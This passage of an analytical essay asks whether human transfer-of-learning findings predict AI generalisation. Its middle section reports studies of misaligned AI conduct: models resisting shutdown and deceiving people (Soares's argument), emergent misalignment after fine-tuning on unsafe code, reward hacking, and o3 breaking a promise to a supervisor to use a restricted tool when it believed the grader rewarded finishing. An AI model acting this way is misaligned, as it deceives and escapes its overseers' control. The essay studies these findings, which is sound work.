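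Predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the better machine changes. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a player who followed it would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play by itself. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. In some runs Centaur never changed machine. Ordinary Llama, which was worse at predicting choices, adapted more naturally.

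The data for that test came from a simple learning formula, not from people. But Namazova and colleagues found the same problem with human data from another game. People explore more in this game when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same game and judged its play human-like because its average score and overall tendency to explore were close to people's. A model can match those averages without responding to the number of turns left.

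In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four experiments, including a task with trees and two gardens like Flesch and colleagues', and changed the instructions to tell Centaur always to answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have stopped predicting people's choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the psychologists' models did in all four experiments. In two of them, it did so even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of earlier choices. Centaur did use the instructions, since its predictions were best with the original ones, but much of its success came from patterns in the sequence of answers.

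Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test, whereas most people can manage about seven. So Centaur doesn't share the limit on working memory that shapes many human choices, whatever it has learned about those choices.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that other language models can come close to Centaur's results on one well-known task when given only a description of it. They argue that a model's activity may resemble a brain's because both have dealt with tasks of the same structure, so the resemblance doesn't imply that the two learn in the same way.

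### A network and its frozen copy

If all these objections failed and a network matched a human brain perfectly on both measures, would findings about how people learn apply to it?

Measures of activity can't settle how a system learns or transfers, because two systems can match on all of them and still differ in what they go on to learn. If we copy a network exactly and freeze the copy's weights, the two networks produce identical activity for any sentence. RSA between them gives a correlation of 1, and they have the same brain score for every voxel in every person. If we then train both on a thousand chess problems, the original may get better at chess, and perhaps better or worse at mathematics, but the copy won't change.

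The reason is visible in the simplest kind of learner, one that changes only its final layer. Let $h(x)$ be its internal activity for input $x$. If it makes an error $e$ on a training example $x_1$, one step of gradient descent changes its answer to another input $x_2$ by:

$$\Delta f(x_2) = \eta \, e \; h(x_1) \cdot h(x_2)$$

The dot product at the end measures how much the activity for the two inputs overlaps, which is the part we can learn about by comparing representations. The step size $\eta$ is part of the learning rule. In the frozen copy, $\eta$ is zero, so nothing transfers, however much the activity overlaps.

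If two systems have the same internal activity and also learn by the same rule, they will transfer in the same way, and comparing their representations could help predict which tasks they will mix up. The frozen copy proves only that the learning rule has to be established separately from the similarity in activity.

The example of a frozen network is realistic, because a deployed language model is normally a frozen copy of the network its developers trained. Two copies can also differ in how they learn when neither is frozen. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with the game of Snake, reinforcement learning raised the model's score in geometry, while training it to copy the correct moves lowered the score. Every version began as the same model, with the same likeness to the brain, so a brain score taken before training could not have predicted this difference.

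For example, Centaur can predict how a person's choices improve over hundreds of trials in the garden task, but its own weights don't change while it makes these predictions.

### What evidence would justify the step?

The most direct way to get the missing evidence about how each system changes would be to track both as they learn. Researchers would give people and a network the same examples in the same order, as in the plant and garden experiments, and test both repeatedly on the practised task and on others. Matching learning curves would be better evidence than matching final scores. Researchers could also scan people's brains before and after training to check whether learning moves activity in the brain and in the network in the same direction, which no study described here does.

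Errors are informative too, because two learners can reach the same score in different ways. If a person and a network each get 80% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of the questions. Agreement on 90% would be well above chance and would suggest that the same things make a question hard for both.

A third kind of evidence comes from damaging the network. If part of a network corresponds to a brain area, disabling that part should impair the abilities that people lose when a stroke damages that area, and spare the ones they keep. Merlin and Toneva's experiment is a step toward this test, but it removed information from the whole network and didn't compare the abilities the network lost with those that patients lose.

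Less drastic interference with a model can also expose a false resemblance. An earlier study found that AI models write more reasoning on problems that take people longer, and presented this as a similarity in how the two think. Vankov and colleagues made one such model, gpt-oss-120b, reason at different lengths or not at all. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, which is hard to explain if the written reasoning was carrying out the processing that takes people time. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which take people longer.

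Shared errors and shared effects of damage would suggest that a person and a network perform a task in similar ways, but they could have learned it differently. Applying the result of the chess trial to a language model would require evidence about learning, ideally that practice on one task changes performance on another by a similar amount in people and in the model.

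## Do values spread through training as skills do?

A language model can be very good at writing code and still lie about whether the code works. AI researchers distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its alignment (how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend). Nearly all the experiments on people, from guessing the size of paper shapes to chess lessons, measured skills. Forecasts about alignment therefore tend to rely instead on evidence of what happened to people's motives as their abilities grew.

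### From hunger to condoms

Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. His main analogy is with inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success at passing on genes, either through its own offspring or by helping relatives. Natural selection favoured this in our ancestors over a very long time, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes. People today could choose their meals and partners purely to spread their genes, but they don't, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving. Human reasoning became general without human motives coming to track what selection had favoured.

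To show how this could happen with AI, Soares imagines a developer that trains a system to let certain characters remove it from video games, as practice for accepting shutdown. The system also learns to answer moral questions well. Then its abilities spread to fields far from its training, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that helps it.

Soares expects this because experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will see bridges fall, whatever the bridges are for. But a chess player who wants to lose can understand the game as well as one who wants to win. Soares adds that a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

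Soares makes a good argument that intelligence doesn't produce good goals by itself. It doesn't show that goals instilled by training will fail, because that depends on how the training works. His claim is also hard to test in advance. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, since a system can know what people approve of without caring about it. That is reasonable, but he admits that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late as a result.

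Some people also deny that human motives diverged from genetic fitness, pointing out that humans haven't gone extinct and that most still want children. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and replies that if people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

### Why evolution couldn't ask for what it selected

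Pope accepts that human motives differ from genetic fitness but thinks we can learn nothing about AI from this difference. Brains do not learn from genetic fitness, so the difference was easy to predict and is not a failure to generalise from training.

Byrnes also finds evolution a poor analogy, and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. Ev wants people to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives. For example, a detector on the tongue makes sweet food rewarding, especially to someone who is hungry. Her design works well when she tests it in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to suppress their hunger. The drives are much the same, but people have invented options that she never considered.

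In this version, Ev is the AI developer and a human lifetime is the training run. Pope's objection doesn't apply, because the story doesn't treat ancient and modern people as one learner in two settings. The story still gives some reason to worry about an AI system that can invent new options for itself. But Ev left for 100,000 years, and Byrnes grants that developers can supervise their systems much more closely.

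In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner explains why evolution probably couldn't make people want genetic fitness directly. A genome can link reward to the taste of sugar because it also builds the taste receptors. But people have to learn the idea of genetic fitness, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one brain to the next, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons to link to reward. A genome with far more capacity would have the same problem.

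The developer of a language model is in a much better position. Before fine-tuning starts, pretraining has given the model some representation of honesty, promises and harm. The developer can write a thousand conversations in which an assistant admits a mistake, and gradient descent will strengthen whatever in the network makes such replies likely. More generally, developers can train on any behaviour they can describe or score.

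Someone who studies programming for a year still likes sugar, because the study leaves the taste receptors and the inborn circuits that make sweetness rewarding largely unchanged. But a language model has no separate place for its drives, and its ability to program and its tendency to be honest depend on the same weights. Developers can therefore instil good conduct more directly than evolution could, but later training in programming can also damage it.

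### Six thousand examples of unsafe code

Betley, Tan and colleagues found a case of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code without disclosing that it has a security flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

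The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model didn't become misaligned in this way, even though the assistant's code was the same. The misalignment apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which came across as a saboteur in one set and a helpful teacher in the other.

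Transfer from Python to questions about world government is far transfer by any ordinary standard, and it took very little training compared with pretraining. The 20% figure overstates how common the behaviour was, since the rate was lower on a broader set of questions. Still, anyone who predicted from psychology that narrow practice would have narrow effects would have been badly wrong.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, propose a mechanism. A gardener who keeps seeds only from the sweetest tomatoes may end up with redder ones too, if the sweet ones were usually red. Similarly, training that rewards one property of a model's answers can spread another property that tends to accompany it. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the change in one training step is:

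$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how much of the trait an answer shows, $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the model's answers, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. It is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

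For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones agree with the user. Overall, 50% agree. If one step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8, the new share is

$$0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

Agreement has risen by four points, although the reward depended only on correctness.

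Soubki and colleagues tested this with a model of half a billion weights and 1,600 multiple-choice sums. Each question included a suggested answer, but the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. This differs slightly from the tomato example, because following a suggestion that is usually right is a good strategy for a model that can't do the sum. But it shows how rewarding accuracy can teach a model to defer to people who are wrong.

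The equation gives the exact change in a trait once we know which answers became more likely, but it doesn't explain why training on code should make hostile answers about world government more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was strong when a model processed the words of morally dubious characters, and was also strong in models with emergent misalignment. Artificially boosting this pattern made a normal model misbehave. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour.

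Pretraining had taught the model how characters of many kinds talk, and training on unsafe code seems to have made the model more likely to talk like one kind. So this training, like much of the training on games, seems to have drawn out something the model had already learned. That would explain why so few examples had such a broad effect, and why so few could undo it.

Bad habits don't always spread this far. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that had loopholes. Both learned to exploit the loopholes, and both also cheated in a chess test. But they sometimes missed shortcuts obvious to the researchers, and the habit carried over only partly to tasks other than coding.

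### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a model could earn high scores either by trying to do what the user wants or by working out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) checks for and producing that. The two approaches look the same whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader:

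1. They wrote a large set of false documents. These implied, for instance, that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking to that extent. Documents about honesty might make a model more honest just by mentioning honesty. Swapping the preferences between the two sets of documents should largely cancel out this effect, because both sets discuss honesty.

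Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
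|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the bigger change came from the belief that honesty pays. Its 9% is less reassuring than it looks, because its honesty depended on who was grading it.

The pattern also appeared with trivial preferences, such as for one of two equivalent ways to write a Python loop. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions were more likely than the early ones to follow the grader's preference over the user's or developer's, while preferences unrelated to the grader changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning for skills had changed a disposition that no one meant to train.

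This may not happen in every model. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3 didn't reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is the open model that Spiesberger and colleagues had searched for copied test questions. Perhaps it had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, to become reward-seeking. One failure to replicate on a different model doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

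### Why variety could favour the wrong strategy

Amodei's reason for training models on many tasks was that breadth should help with tasks nobody had included. The same breadth may also spread a motive, such as seeking reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare.

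A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model trains for $T$ steps, spread evenly over $N$ environments. In each environment it can use a habit that works only there, or it can work out what the grader checks, which works everywhere. Each rewarded step multiplies a strategy's weight by $e^s$. The general strategy gains from all $T$ steps, but each local habit gains from only $T/N$. If $g$ and $h$ are the weights of the general strategy and of one local habit, and $g_0$ and $h_0$ are their starting values, then:

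$$\frac{g}{h} = \frac{g_0}{h_0} \, e^{\,s\,(T - T/N)}$$

Suppose the general strategy starts out 100 times rarer than the local habit, with $s = 0.1$ and $T = 100$. It stays 100 times rarer with one environment but ends up about 81 times more common with ten.

But this formula isn't specific to graders. "Do what the user is asking for" also works in every environment, so variety should favour it over local habits just as much as it favours following the grader. The two strategies lead to different behaviour only where the grader makes mistakes, and in those cases following the grader earns more reward. If the grader never made mistakes, both would earn the same reward, and whichever was more common at the start of training would probably stay ahead.

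*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has evidence that both factors matter in practice. It used data from 318 training runs to try to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. How common a behaviour was beforehand helped with the prediction, but some behaviours became much more or less common during training. Predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured each behaviour. This suggests that developers could prevent reward-seeking both by making good intentions common before reinforcement learning starts and by removing the mistakes that reward anything else.

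### When good behaviour spreads

If a few thousand examples of sabotage can change a model's conduct on unrelated topics, examples of good conduct might do the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this by using reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education. The situations called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They report that, compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation, this model did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of good behaviour, including in areas that the training hadn't covered. The gains also persisted when people tried to make the model misbehave.

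Pope predicted this in 2023. He expected training a model to act a certain way in one situation to mainly make it act similarly in similar situations. He also compared eight alignment methods with eleven capabilities advances, and didn't expect any of the advances to stop any of the methods from working. His main exception was methods that depend on a network's exact internal structure. He was more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because models get most of their values from data and small changes could build up.

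Later experiments support him on the main point, since dispositions do spread. But he couldn't have known that a network can generalize between things most people wouldn't consider much alike, such as a hidden flaw in a piece of code and a plan to enslave humanity.

Another argument for optimism, which Byrnes attributes to Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that knowing what we want is easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI system could likewise have learned to reject things far beyond its present skill, so its values would already be in place when it gained the skill. Byrnes accepts this for a system that really has the right motive, but he doubts whether the motive would survive once the system keeps inventing options that nobody had in mind during training. He remains mostly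 pessimistic.

The benchmarks can't settle that doubt, because a model that had learned to give graders what they want would also do well on tests of good behaviour if it recognised them as tests. Researchers could investigate further by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to a model trained on beneficial traits, and then again after a long course of reinforcement learning on code. If the model kept its promises under both sets of false documents each time, its honesty would not just be a way of pleasing the grader. Pope himself recommended checking whether each new advance in capabilities weakens existing alignment methods, and this experiment would be a demanding version of that check.

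## Which human findings still help to predict how AI systems generalise?

Studies of human practice were little help in predicting emergent misalignment, but they can still be useful when networks share the cause of the human result. Researchers have tested whether two well-known findings about people also hold in networks: the general factor in test scores and the benefit of learning a principle from varied examples.

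### How a general factor comes out of a table of scores

Suppose five pupils take three tests, each with ten questions.

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dee | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Eve | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Vocabulary has a correlation of 0.8 with arithmetic and 0.7 with puzzles, and arithmetic has a correlation of 0.5 with puzzles. A method called principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then looks for the weighted total that varies most from pupil to pupil, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1:

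$$G = 0.62\,z_{\text{vocabulary}} + 0.57\,z_{\text{arithmetic}} + 0.54\,z_{\text{puzzles}}$$

This total has a variance of 2.34. The three tests together have a variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.34 / 3 = 78% of it. With three tests, this share would be 33% even if they were unrelated, and it can't be lower. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is particular to each. Some studies report the general factor's share of all the variance and others its share of only the common part, so their percentages aren't always comparable.

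In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. This factor describes differences between people, so it doesn't show that each brain has a single organ of intelligence.

### Why people's scores rise and fall together

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare three explanations for why people's scores on different tests are correlated. The most popular is a common cause. Some general property of the brain might affect all the scores, just as several thermometers agree because the temperature affects them all. The main objection is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the property is.

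Tests may also correlate because they use some of the same mental processes. For example, a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test both require reading and attention. Thorndike supported this explanation, which applies his idea of shared elements to test scores. Critics reply that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the others intact.

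In the third explanation, called mutualism, abilities help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more new words. Van der Maas and colleagues describe growth with equations from ecology. When growth stops, each ability has the value

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $K_i$ is the level that ability $i$ would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ adds to it. Take two abilities whose separate limits $K_1$ and $K_2$ are unrelated and vary equally, and let each ability add a fraction $c$ of its own level to the other. Solving the two equations gives

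$$\text{correlation} = \frac{2c}{1 + c^2}$$

If $c$ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, about what psychologists find in people, even though nothing causes both abilities.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. This favours mutualism over a common cause, but nobody was assigned to learn more words, so something else could have driven both.

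Explanations of the general factor have different consequences for transfer. Under mutualism, learning words improves reasoning. If tests draw on overlapping processes, practice on one test helps with another only if it improves a process that both use. If the scores have a common cause, practice on one test needn't help with any other. A general factor is therefore compatible with a lot of transfer or with none.

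### The general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

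Both figures are higher than in people, partly because of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck affects its score less. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also left out spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor.

Among newer models too, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

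Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the factor has weakened since developers began training models specifically for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure comes from only four models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and found that the first component accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. In this larger sample, there is little sign that the factor is disappearing.

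Finding a similar factor in people and AI models doesn't show that their minds are similar. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people and ten models a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even though the models always had the record.

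### More of everything

Models differ enormously in how much computation and data went into training them. Developers who can afford more usually add more legal text, code and mathematics together, which alone can produce a general factor in models' test scores.

Suppose law and coding have no effect on each other, and that a model's score in each depends on its training budget and on something particular to that subject. If differences in budget spread the scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the particular part adds a standard deviation of 10, then

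$$\text{correlation} = \frac{20^2}{20^2 + 10^2} = 0.8$$

This is about the average correlation in Zhu's data, produced without any transfer.

Three studies checked how much of the pattern remains after removing differences in release date or size:

| Study | What it measured | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of all variance (19 models, 5 benchmarks) | 90% | 77% | Release date |
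| Zhu | First factor's share of common variance (96 configurations, 12 benchmarks) | 74.5% | 59.6% | Release date |
| Kearns | Average correlation (19 reasoning tasks) | 0.64 | 0.48 | Number of weights |

The last row comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which concludes that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu's drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

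Transfer may not explain all of the correlation that remains, because release date is only a rough guide to a model's training. If release date captured half the variance due to budget in the example above, the correlation would still be 200 / 300 = 0.67 with no transfer. The adjustment can also remove some real transfer if larger models transfer more between subjects, because it removes the effect of size.

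In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

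Epoch AI found slight evidence that a model's abilities depend on what its developer concentrates on, rather than on one general ability. The first component of its data accounted for about half the variance. A weaker second component separated models that were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents, had its Claude models of the time at the computer-use end. If one general ability determined performance on every task, that work should have made the models exceptional at mathematics too.

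### A prediction from the general factor

The general factor is already useful for comparing models. Zhu left out one benchmark of paid or practical work at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the model's average on the other eleven. The average accounted for 77% of the differences between models' scores. A company choosing between two models for a new kind of office task can therefore learn a lot from their general scores.

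Using the factor to predict the effects of training is much riskier. Working-memory training hardly changes people's reasoning scores, even though the two abilities correlate, probably because the correlation comes from things the training doesn't alter. A network's training budget is an obvious equivalent of those things, so the human finding should carry over.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) makes some forecasts of this kind for specific dates. One is that coding and graduate-level science scores will still have a correlation above 0.5 in May 2027, in any group of more than 30 leading models. This forecast is easy to check, but it would probably come true in either of the scenarios Epoch AI describes.

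An experiment on one model would separate them better. Developers could train one copy of a thoroughly trained model further on organic chemistry until its score on new chemistry questions rises by 10 points. They would train a second copy on the same amount of general text to control for the effect of extra training. Across different models, a correlation of 0.8 means that a model 10 points better at chemistry is typically about 8 points better at an unrelated subject such as contract law, if scores on the two tests have the same spread.

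The chemistry copy should beat the other copy by less than 2 points in contract law. An average lead of 4 points or more across several pairs of unrelated subjects would refute this prediction. Starting with a thoroughly trained model matters because a base model might improve in every subject just by learning to give readable answers.

### Two stories are better than one

A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

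Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had people read one or more stories before they tried a problem with a similar solution. In one story, an army splits into small groups that converge on a fortress by different roads. In another, firefighters surround a fire and spray it from all sides. Without a hint, only about a fifth of people who had read a single story used it. People who had read two stories did so more often.

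Comparing stories probably helps transfer because it separates the principle from its setting. A reader who knows only the army story may remember it as a story about warfare, but the army and fire-hose stories have little in common apart from the convergence. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who described this common principle more fully were also more likely to solve the new problem, both before and after a hint. This doesn't prove that the description helped, since better reasoners may have been better at both. The transfer may also be fragile, because in some experiments it disappeared when there was a delay or a change of setting between the story and the problem.

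### When networks stop looking up the answer

Variety can help networks even if they don't deliberately compare two stories, because training on varied tasks penalises any rule that depends on the details of a single task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety is needed.

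Their tasks resembled working out a shop's prices from its bills. Each shop has a hidden list of eight prices, $w$, and each bill gives the quantities bought, $x$, and a slightly inaccurate total:

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

A transformer sees up to 16 bills from one shop and has to predict the next total, with its weights frozen. It could do this in two ways. It could remember every price list from training, check which ones fit the bills, and average those, giving list $i$ a weight proportional to

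$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w_i \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Or it could calculate the prices from the bills with a standard method called ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

Here $X$ holds the quantities from all the bills so far, $y$ holds their totals, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Looking up known lists gives the best possible predictions for shops in the training data, but only the calculation works well for new shops.

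Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of linear regression tasks but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved as if it were choosing among the tasks it had seen in training, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards a general method for solving regression problems. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to choosing among known tasks, while above it, more training brought the network closer to the general method, even though choosing among known tasks would have given a lower training loss.

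The network probably switched because one procedure is easier to learn than tens of thousands of lists. Larger networks, which have more room for lists, needed more variety before they switched, and networks trained with stronger weight decay needed less. If the same holds for language models, a very large one may need more variety than a small one before it learns a general rule.

How widely the training tasks differ matters, as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as an arrow and trains transformers only on arrows within a certain angle of a central direction. The transformers began to succeed on arrows pointing almost the opposite way once the training arrows spread to about 120° from the centre (180° would cover every direction). Training on thousands of shops with nearly the same prices might therefore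 teach a network very little about a shop with very different prices.

The shift itself is reliable. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it again in a similar regression task and in a task about drawing balls from urns. The closest direct comparison is the experiment in which people and transformers learned either a rule or its answers, and variety made both more likely to learn the rule. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a possible mechanism, supported by tests on models like GPT-2, in which a network first learns the structure its tasks share and then learns what is particular to each one much faster.

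### Does more variety help a large model?

Evidence from pretrained models is weaker. *Forge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on hard planning and optimisation problems. When trained on three kinds of problem, the model averaged 53.0 on tests unlike the training. When trained on ten kinds, with less than a third as much data on each, it averaged 53.6. This difference is too small to support *Forge*'s conclusion that diversity matters more than quantity. In the *SPIRAL* experiments, too, training on three games instead of poker alone raised the smallest model's average by only about one point.

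Pretraining may explain why a few more games add little. The pretraining text already covers armies, fires and tumours, the kind of variety that Gick and Holyoak's readers lacked.

A larger set of tasks is also more likely to include one that closely resembles the test, which would improve the score through shared elements even if variety had no effect. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) controls for this by training some networks without the tasks most closely related to the test. It also trains a network on 16 tasks for twice as long, so that each task gets as much training as it would in a network trained on eight.

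Varied training can also favour reward-seeking, so the human finding about variety helps to predict that a network will learn something general, but not that it will learn the intended rule.

### A prediction from varied practice

A fair test needs a principle that the model can't have learned in pretraining. Researchers could invent a bookkeeping rule, such as counting every third payment to the same supplier double, and fine-tune two copies of a model on 10,000 worked examples each. One copy would see 1,000 examples from each of ten kinds of business, and the other would see ten examples from each of 1,000 kinds. Both would then answer questions about kinds of business that neither had seen. The training data would exclude any examples too similar to those questions.

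If variety helps here as it does in people and small transformers, the copy trained on varied examples should score at least 10 points higher on the new businesses. Its lead should also grow when both copies train for longer on the same examples, as the turning point in Raventós and colleagues' experiment implies. The prediction would be refuted if the lead averaged less than 2 points across several invented rules, with scores well below the maximum.

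The researchers could also repeat the questions with a reminder that the rule might apply. If the reminder helped the copy trained on less varied examples do as well as the other, that copy had learned the rule but failed to recognise where to use it, like the people who needed a hint before they used the army story to solve the tumour problem.
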